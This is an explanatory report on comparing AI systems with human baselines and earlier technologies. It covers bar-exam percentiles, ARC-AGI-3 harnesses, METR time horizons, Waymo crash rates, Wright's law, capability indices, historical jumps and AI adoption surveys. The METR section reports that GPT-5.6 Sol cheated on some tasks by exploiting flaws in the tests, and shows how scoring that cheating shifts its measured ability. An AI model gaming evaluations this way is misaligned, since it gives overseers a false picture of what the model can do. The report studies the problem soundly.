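Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and justify whatever they compare the model with instead.

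Cowley and colleagues applied their own advice in a study of learning from few examples. They generated pictures of nonsense objects so that people couldn't use what they knew about dogs or chairs, and they labelled the classes of objects with letters, which carry no hints. They showed people blurred reminders of the objects so that the task wouldn't become a memory test. They paid roughly $15 an hour and analysed answers from 134 people.

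| Examples seen of the object's class | Difficulty | People correct | Program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Five | Hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One | Easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| One | Hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The program did better than people on hard items when it had five examples, and much worse when it had one. Cowley and colleagues attribute the drop to how it handled the imbalance between classes with five examples and a class with one. It labelled each new picture by finding the stored pictures most like it, which put a class with only one stored picture at a disadvantage. A better labelling rule might have reduced the drop without teaching the program anything new about the objects.

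### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for people who want to practise law in the United States. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed around the 90th percentile of test-takers.

Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that the percentile appeared to be based on the scores of people who took the February exam in Illinois. Those scores tend to be lower because most law graduates take the exam in July, and many February test-takers are retaking it after failing. He also estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test-takers.

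| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, but its percentile falls by more than 40 points as the comparison group changes. Martínez also questioned the essay scores, because the researchers who tested GPT-4 hadn't followed the official grading procedure.

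The best row depends on the question. Someone asking whether GPT-4 could have qualified as a lawyer doesn't need a percentile, since 298 was above the passing score everywhere that used the exam. The last row is more relevant to someone comparing GPT-4 with working lawyers, because the people in it could go on to practise. Even then, the exam was only an indicator of legal ability, and GPT-4 did worst on the essays, which are closer to what lawyers write at work. GPT-4 is long out of date, but readers can make the same mistake with any model whose developer reports a percentile without describing the test-takers it was compared with.

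### ARC-AGI-3 and the meaning of 100%

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has several levels. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation scores an AI system by how few actions it needs, such as key presses or clicks:

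level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the human baseline for the level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took. An AI scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and about 6% if it takes four times as many. A level's score can't exceed 115%, and it is zero if the AI doesn't finish the level. Later levels count for more in the score for the whole game, which can't exceed 100%.

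The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to about ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them finished. This selection guaranteed the 100% figure, which does not measure how often people succeed. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%.

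An AI system that scores 100% has matched the median successful player on every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, excluding those who got stuck. Only two of 14 players finished a game called bp35, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

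When the test came out, its headline comparison was 100% for people and less than 1% for the best AI models. This overstated the gap, the bias Buckner warned about, but the gap was still very large if the average person scored close to 48%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% on a set of private games, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes information to a model during a test and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and each model decides what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

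| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept access to its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move. In Firestone's terms, the loss of memory limited the model's performance but did not show that it lacked competence.

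The Provider Adapter harness matches the human test more closely, because people remember their reasons from one move to the next. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of this kind, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had published the comparison itself. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder quotes him as saying that different settings create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

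Even with matched memory, people saw a coloured picture while the model read a text version of the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games, finished every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. This suggests that the spatial format caused some of Gemini's trouble. But the copies weren't exact, because some of the puzzles depend on space, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The foundation had already argued that the format wasn't the obstacle, since a specially written harness raised another model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. The same harness left that model's score at zero on a second game.

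Tools can change the comparison too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports "super-human action efficiency" for an agent that writes search programs in Python to plan its moves, while the human testers couldn't run code. The claim also covers only the levels the agent finished. In one run it finished 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those, which is about half of all the public levels.

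Cost also depends on what the tester counts. The foundation paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42% of the games they try, a finished game costs about $35. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, nearly ten times as much. The comparison is rough, because the 42% comes from the easier public games. The foundation also calculated that the energy a person's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's, because Astra's price covers much more than electricity.

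Astra's result is strong evidence that an AI system can learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. It used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most problems outside games.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

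METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures what it calls a time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people need for each one. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *H* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The 4 hours is the time a person needs, not the time the model works, and the model can't be trusted with 4-hour jobs because it fails half of them.

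The unit depends on which people METR times. In its 2025 paper on the method, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix problems in the project. A model with a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore have a horizon of only a few minutes based on maintainers' times. The contractors are the better match for a model that is also new to the project. METR also uses times only from people who completed the task, so its baseline, like the one for ARC-AGI-3, leaves out failures.

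In June 2026 METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 20, fails in 20, and gets a passing score in 60 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% (20 out of 40) if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80% if the tester counts them as successes. Depending on that choice, the model's time horizon could be shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer.

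METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The first is about a day and a half of work and the last is nearly seven weeks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who gets no working software from it, but it may understate what the model could do without a loophole. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do honestly as on tasks it couldn't, which isn't a safe assumption. It would be better to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

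METR also has the least human evidence on long tasks. Timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive, so METR has measured human times for only a handful of its tasks longer than eight hours and relies on estimates for the rest. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures for GPT-5.6 Sol extend the curve well beyond the range it was designed for. Forecasters who use the newest models to project the trend in time horizons are relying on its least certain points.

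### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving allows a closer match, because people and machines do the same job on the same streets, and the outcome measured, a crash, matters in itself. In a study published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the cars' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same areas. The study covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They left out motorways, where the taxis weren't yet carrying the public, and adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where the taxis drove most.

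Kusano and colleagues also had to define a crash the same way for Waymo's taxis and human drivers. Waymo must report even minor contacts to the federal government, while many people never report a scraped bumper to the police. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make the taxis look worse than they are. Instead, the researchers compared crashes with similar outcomes, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, and corrected the human figures for injuries that people don't report.

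The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. Such crashes are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The taxis had not driven far enough to show much about deaths alone. American drivers have about one fatal crash for every 80 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in the distance the taxis covered.

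The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right benchmark for predicting what happens if driverless taxis replace ordinary car journeys, but too easy a standard for someone choosing between a driverless taxi and one driven by a sober professional. Remote staff can also advise Waymo's cars, so the crash rate describes the whole service and not the software alone. The rate applies to the roads and weather in which the cars drove, so predicting their safety on snowy country roads would require data from those roads.

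## Comparing the speed of progress with that of other technologies

A crash rate or a test score describes an AI system at one point in time. Forecasters also want to know how fast AI is improving, and how that compares with progress in computer chips, solar panels or DNA sequencing. Researchers have years of price data for those technologies. AI's record is shorter, and nobody has found a unit for AI progress that works as well as dollars per watt does for solar panels.

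### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties the fall in cost to production instead of time:

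cost = *a* × output⁻ᵇ

Output here means the number of units ever made, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* controls how quickly the cost falls. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about 20%, because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.80. At that rate, a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

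If production slows, the cost keeps falling at the same rate under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's law, which ties it to total output. Past data rarely show which law is right, because both give the same forecast when total output grows by a constant percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that output grew roughly this way for almost every technology it examined. For example, if total output doubles every two years and *b* is 0.32, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and a chart of the cost fits either law. Forecasters therefore can't use a trend from years when AI investment kept growing to work out whether a cut in investment would slow progress.

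### How well the two laws forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several variants on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of cost data for each. They chose a past date, fitted each law to the costs known by then, and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. According to the formula they fitted to the errors, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

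A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, so averaging their forecasts reduces the error only a little.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how the errors grow. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data, and treated cost as a trend with random good and bad years added. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error (in the logarithm of the cost) is proportional to

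*t* + *t*² / *m*

Here *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *t* term comes from future years being better or worse than the trend, and the *t*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend itself. With five yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, these terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend. AI forecasters are often in this position, because many of their data series are only a few years old.

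Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. On average, the size of the random yearly changes rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The table applies this relationship and the formula above to a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes.

| Fall in cost per year | Fall over five years if the trend continues | Range that should contain about two outcomes in three |
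|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2-fold | 1.0-fold to 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold to 2.3-fold |
| 50% | 32-fold | 6-fold to 180-fold |

The true ranges are wider still, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. Although solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

These results apply to technologies that were already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. In forecasts of more than about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than the trend implied. A forecaster can apply the error sizes to AI only after deciding that AI belongs with the improving technologies, and should probably treat those errors as a minimum.

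### Price per token and price per finished job

Both laws need a unit that stays the same over time. Farmer and Lafond say electricity fits this requirement well, since a kilowatt-hour does the same work in any year, while television sets fit it poorly, since a modern set is far better than an early one. They kept the televisions anyway because removing every doubtful case would have left little data.

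AI is closer to the televisions. Developers sell access to their models by the token, and that price is easy to chart, but what customers want is a finished job. What a finished job costs also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

In an invented example, a new model costs a tenth as much per token as an old one but writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

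| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10 times lower |
| Tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 50,000 | 25 times higher |
| Cost per attempt | $0.02 | $0.05 | 2.5 times higher |
| Cost per success, easy job (success rate 50% and 90%) | $0.04 | $0.056 | 1.4 times higher |
| Cost per success, hard job (success rate 0.1% and 50%) | $20 | $0.10 | 200 times lower |

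Progress is tenfold when measured by the price of a token. When measured by the cost of a success, it is slightly negative for the easy job and 200-fold for the hard one. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $1, a success on the easy job costs $2.04 with the old model and $1.17 with the new one, so the new model becomes cheaper for both jobs.

ARC Prize found something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra. On the Standard harness, the run with maximum reasoning scored much higher than the run with no extra reasoning and cost about half as much, which a chart of prices per token would not have shown.

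The price of a fixed job, such as translating a standard contract to a set level of accuracy, would be a much better measure for testing Wright's law on AI. Researchers would also need to know how many such jobs AI systems had completed. A fixed job stops being informative about the best models once they all do it well, so its price over time could show how cheap an old ability had become but not how fast new ones were arriving.

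### A straight line and a steep curve

AI progress looks very different on two measures of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 then, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, a nearly linear rise. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown much faster on its own scale. METR estimated in January 2026 that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by others put the doubling time nearer four months. At those rates, the time horizon grows between 8-fold and 17-fold a year.

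Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line on a chart that counts doublings. Epoch AI's researchers plot time horizons this way when they compare them with the index. A forecaster can't say whether AI is improving steadily or explosively without knowing which axis shows equal gains in ability as equal distances, as a thermometer does for temperature.

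Equal distances on a linear or logarithmic chart of METR's time horizons don't necessarily represent equal gains in capability. If each added minute were an equal gain, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance over Claude Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI. METR estimated a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If each doubling were an equal gain, going from one minute to two would be as large an advance as going from one week to two. METR's data are consistent with both assumptions, though some people find the second more natural.

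The points on the capability index depend on an assumption too. Epoch AI estimates them with the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The σ stands for an S-shaped curve that converts the result into a score between 0% and 100%. When α is 1, a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The formula therefore treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. As Lewis notes, that follows from the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well.

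The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index to make that score 150, so it makes no sense to say that a model with 165 points is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem, because most reasonable curves would produce a similar overall trend. He worries more about the benchmarks, because researchers design new ones to tell current models apart. If models began improving more slowly and researchers responded with tests that covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores on each new test would still climb quickly, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The formula can correct for this only if the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

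The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, while growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits curves to early data on four measures and checks them against later data. The capability index, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests all showed acceleration. Two separate lines fit these three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and models get only five attempts at each, with no outside tools.

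Three of the four results support acceleration, but they aren't independent. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Lewis adds that the index and time horizons may share the same measurement errors. The evidence for acceleration is good in programming and mathematics, but weaker for work that is hard to check, such as advising a client. The WeirdML result is a reason not to assume the same speed-up there, although its early data cover only about a year.

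Forecasters can still use these measures to rank models and predict future scores. For example, they can extend a straight line to estimate when the best model will score 175 on the index. A longer record wouldn't let them estimate when AI will be "twice as capable", because that isn't clearly defined.

### Growth in inputs and growth in results

Other forecasters compare AI with past technologies by how much computing power goes into it. In 2024 Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute, about fourfold a year, with some of the fastest expansions on record. Training compute had grown faster than mobile phone use from 1980 to 1987 (twofold a year), solar capacity from 2001 to 2010 (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing from 2008 to 2015 (3.3-fold).

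Training compute measures an input to only the largest AI projects, whereas phone ownership measures a result across a whole market. The nearest AI equivalent to phone ownership would be the number of people who use AI.

Two measures of the same technology can change at very different rates. Solar capacity grew by half each year in the 2000s, while the cost of a panel fell by about 10% a year over the long run. A forecaster who compared AI's training compute with solar capacity would find AI growing faster by a factor of less than three each year. Comparing it with panel prices instead would show a much larger gap without revealing anything more about AI.

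Fourfold growth in compute also doesn't mean that AI becomes four times as useful. Developers get more from each operation as methods improve, and forecasters have misjudged how fast this happens. Developers may also need ever more compute for each further gain. During years of rapid growth in compute, the capability index rose at a steady rate in points, and those points have no fixed value.

Epoch AI's comparison is more useful for judging how long the growth can last. Training compute that grows fourfold a year would increase about a millionfold in ten years. Growth in phone ownership had to slow once most people had a phone, and growth in training compute will have to slow when developers run short of chips, electricity or money. So very fast growth in an input is also a reason to look for an early limit.

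### How AI Impacts measured sudden jumps

A trend may also break. AI Impacts searched history for cases where a technology suddenly leapt ahead, to learn how likely AI is to do the same. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

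Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value departed from it.

Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The crossing took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest passenger liner (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Ships had been getting faster gradually for about 80 years. AI Impacts estimated that, in the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean, the flight was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier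 rate.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become fast. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, but early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Their speed improved for 16 years before their range reached about 1,600 miles, and the record then reflected all of that improvement at once. Grace makes a similar point about long-range missiles, and notes that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

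AI could produce jumps in the same way when a job needs many steps to go right. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of jobs without a mistake. At 99% it finishes 82%. An employer who only counts finished jobs would see a much bigger improvement than a researcher who measures single steps.

Another of the ten events was the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it projected the trend in British warship sizes, assuming either a straight line or constant percentage growth. By that method, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. But warship growth had been accelerating, and a curve that fits this acceleration makes the ship only 11 or 13 years early. The measured size of a jump can therefore depend mostly on which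 curve the researcher fits to the earlier data.

The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its cargo holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. A record on one measure, including an AI benchmark, may have little economic value. Nuclear weapons, another of the ten events, increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the energy released per dollar.

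### How often jumps happen

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that it suspected of containing jumps, so this figure is a poor base rate for technology in general, and AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper limit. Averaged over all the years of data, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors hadn't chosen them with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies. He then guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%.

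| Estimate | How the cases were chosen | Share with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, large and robust | Trends suspected of jumping | 32% |
| Sempere, big | A general list of technologies | 24% |
| Sempere, large and robust | The same list, with a guessed correction | 8% |

Sempere's list is a better sample, but his measurements are weaker. AI Impacts calculated each jump from data, while he relied on his own judgment and suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. The 8% also rests on a correction that he didn't test. That figure is still the better starting point for a technology that wasn't chosen because it jumped. He estimated that a technology that does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any year, or roughly 0.1% a year across all technologies.

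He then raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a 2% chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. Together these imply a chance of about 5% over ten years. He said the adjustment came from his forecasting experience rather than a formal method, so it carries much less weight than the count it started from.

### Applying the record of jumps to AI

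AI Impacts included two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, an image-recognition program that greatly reduced errors in a 2012 competition, was only a few years ahead of trend, though the earlier trend covered just two years.

Large jumps are missing partly because jumps are measured in years of earlier progress. If a time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A ten-year jump would therefore take a model straight from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years. In a slow-moving record such as the speed of ships, a modest improvement is enough for a jump of centuries. Forecasters who want to find jumps in AI should use a much shorter threshold, such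 as one or two years of earlier progress.

Reasoning models were a jump by that standard. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on Epoch AI's index, while the best model of the older type scored 135.2. The 7.5-point gap was about a year of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was small by historical standards, but the faster growth that followed has added much more to the index.

Grace noticed the same pattern in other technologies. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should give more weight to a faster trend afterwards and shouldn't assume that progress will pause until the old trend catches up.

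Researchers follow AI on many benchmarks, which makes a large jump on at least one of them more likely. If each of 100 measures has a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, we should expect one jump every ten years on average. A jump on one of many benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a general leap than a jump on a measure chosen beforehand. In AI Impacts' data, narrow features of products, such as the size of a ship, also jumped more often than other measures, with an average of 4.6 jumps per trend against 0.7. Forecasters should expect individual AI benchmarks to be more erratic than measures of AI's value to its users.

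The rarity of jumps does not guarantee that people will have time to prepare. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows from one hour to a 40-hour working week in about 21 months while staying on trend.

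## Comparing adoption and economic effects with those of earlier technologies

An AI model that can do a week's work affects the economy only once someone uses it for that work. To estimate how soon that will happen, forecasters often compare AI's spread with that of personal computers, the internet or electric motors. Whether AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, as many people claim, depends on the starting year chosen for each technology, who counts as a user and how much use is required.

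### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a survey of more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The survey copied the wording of government surveys about computers that began in 1984, so both groups answered nearly the same question. In late 2024, about 40% of adults said they used generative AI for work or other purposes.

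The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) counts each technology's age from its first mass-market product. For the PC this was IBM's machine of August 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The paper dates the internet from April 1995, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic. These dates came partly from asking ChatGPT. By this count, generative AI reached 40% of adults in under two years, while the internet took about five years and the PC about twelve.

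The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter. In the latest wave, from spring 2026, 61.8% of adults used generative AI (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Reaching that level took three and a half years from ChatGPT's release, half as long as the internet took to reach 60%.

The comparison could start from other years. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Generative AI is also older than ChatGPT, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The table repeats the comparison with these dates.

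| Technology | Counted from | Years to reach about 40% | Years to reach about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Under 2 | 3.5 |
| Generative AI | GPT-3, 2020 | About 4 | About 6 |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | About 5 | About 7 |
| PC | IBM PC, 1981 | About 12 | 12 to 20 |
| PC | Apple II and rivals, 1977 | About 16 | 16 to 24 |

Generative AI has spread much faster than the PC did, whichever of these dates the count starts from. Its lead over the internet shrinks to about a year if the count starts with GPT-3. But moving only AI's date would be unfair, because GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers, and universities were using the internet long before 1995. A fair comparison uses one rule, such as starting from the first mass-market product, for every technology.

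Revised data can also distort the comparison. Bick and colleagues first put adoption in August 2024 at 39.4%, but their current series gives 44.6% for the same quarter. Subtracting the original figure from the latest adoption rate gives a rise of 22 percentage points, while the current series shows a rise of 17. An early version of their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the 2026 journal version finds that it spread faster.

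Generative AI was also easier to start using than the PC or the internet. In the 1980s people had to buy an expensive machine to use a PC, and in the 1990s they needed a modem and a subscription to get online. By 2022 most people already had a device and a connection, and ChatGPT was free to try. In the early version of the paper, nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34% of adults used AI after two years and 5% used a PC after three. At work the shares were 27% and 25%.

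Whether to adjust for existing phones and internet connections depends on the question. A company that wants to know how quickly a new AI product could reach the public should count them, because its product will benefit from them. But they make fast adoption weaker evidence of a product's value, since a person who paid for a PC in 1984 showed more clearly that they wanted one than a person who opens a free website does.

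Newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, so forecasters should expect AI to spread faster than the PC did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extended this trend to 2022 and got a typical adoption time of around ten years, give or take about five depending on what share of people counts as adoption. ChatGPT spread much faster than that, with 10% of Americans using it weekly in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

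### From users to hours of work

The polling company Verasight claims that AI has had "the steepest adoption curve for any major consumer technology on record", with people adopting it about twice as fast as television. Verasight counted everyone who had used an AI tool at least once in the past month. Households with a television in the 1950s had paid for it, so the two figures measure different levels of commitment.

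Stricter definitions give much lower numbers for AI. All the figures below describe the United States in spring 2026 and come from the survey by Bick and colleagues. The second is from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the last three are from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| What counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for anything | 61.8% |
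| Employed adults who use it for their job | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for their job last week | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 2.2% |

Daily use is also much less common than any use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that about a quarter of generative AI users use it every day, which would be roughly 15% of adults. The last two rows of the table matter most for forecasting economic effects, but forecasters can't compare them with figures for the PC. Bick and colleagues had to write new questions about time, and their comparison with 1984 covers only whether people used the technology.

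Estimates of AI adoption by firms can depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. The share immediately rose to 17% (the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*), and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 18% for the three months from November. In a chart that joins the two series, adoption appears to nearly double within weeks, mostly because the question changed.

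The share has grown modestly since then, staying between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that slightly more firms, over 20%, had planned to use AI in the first half of 2026, although firms' plans a year earlier had been about right.

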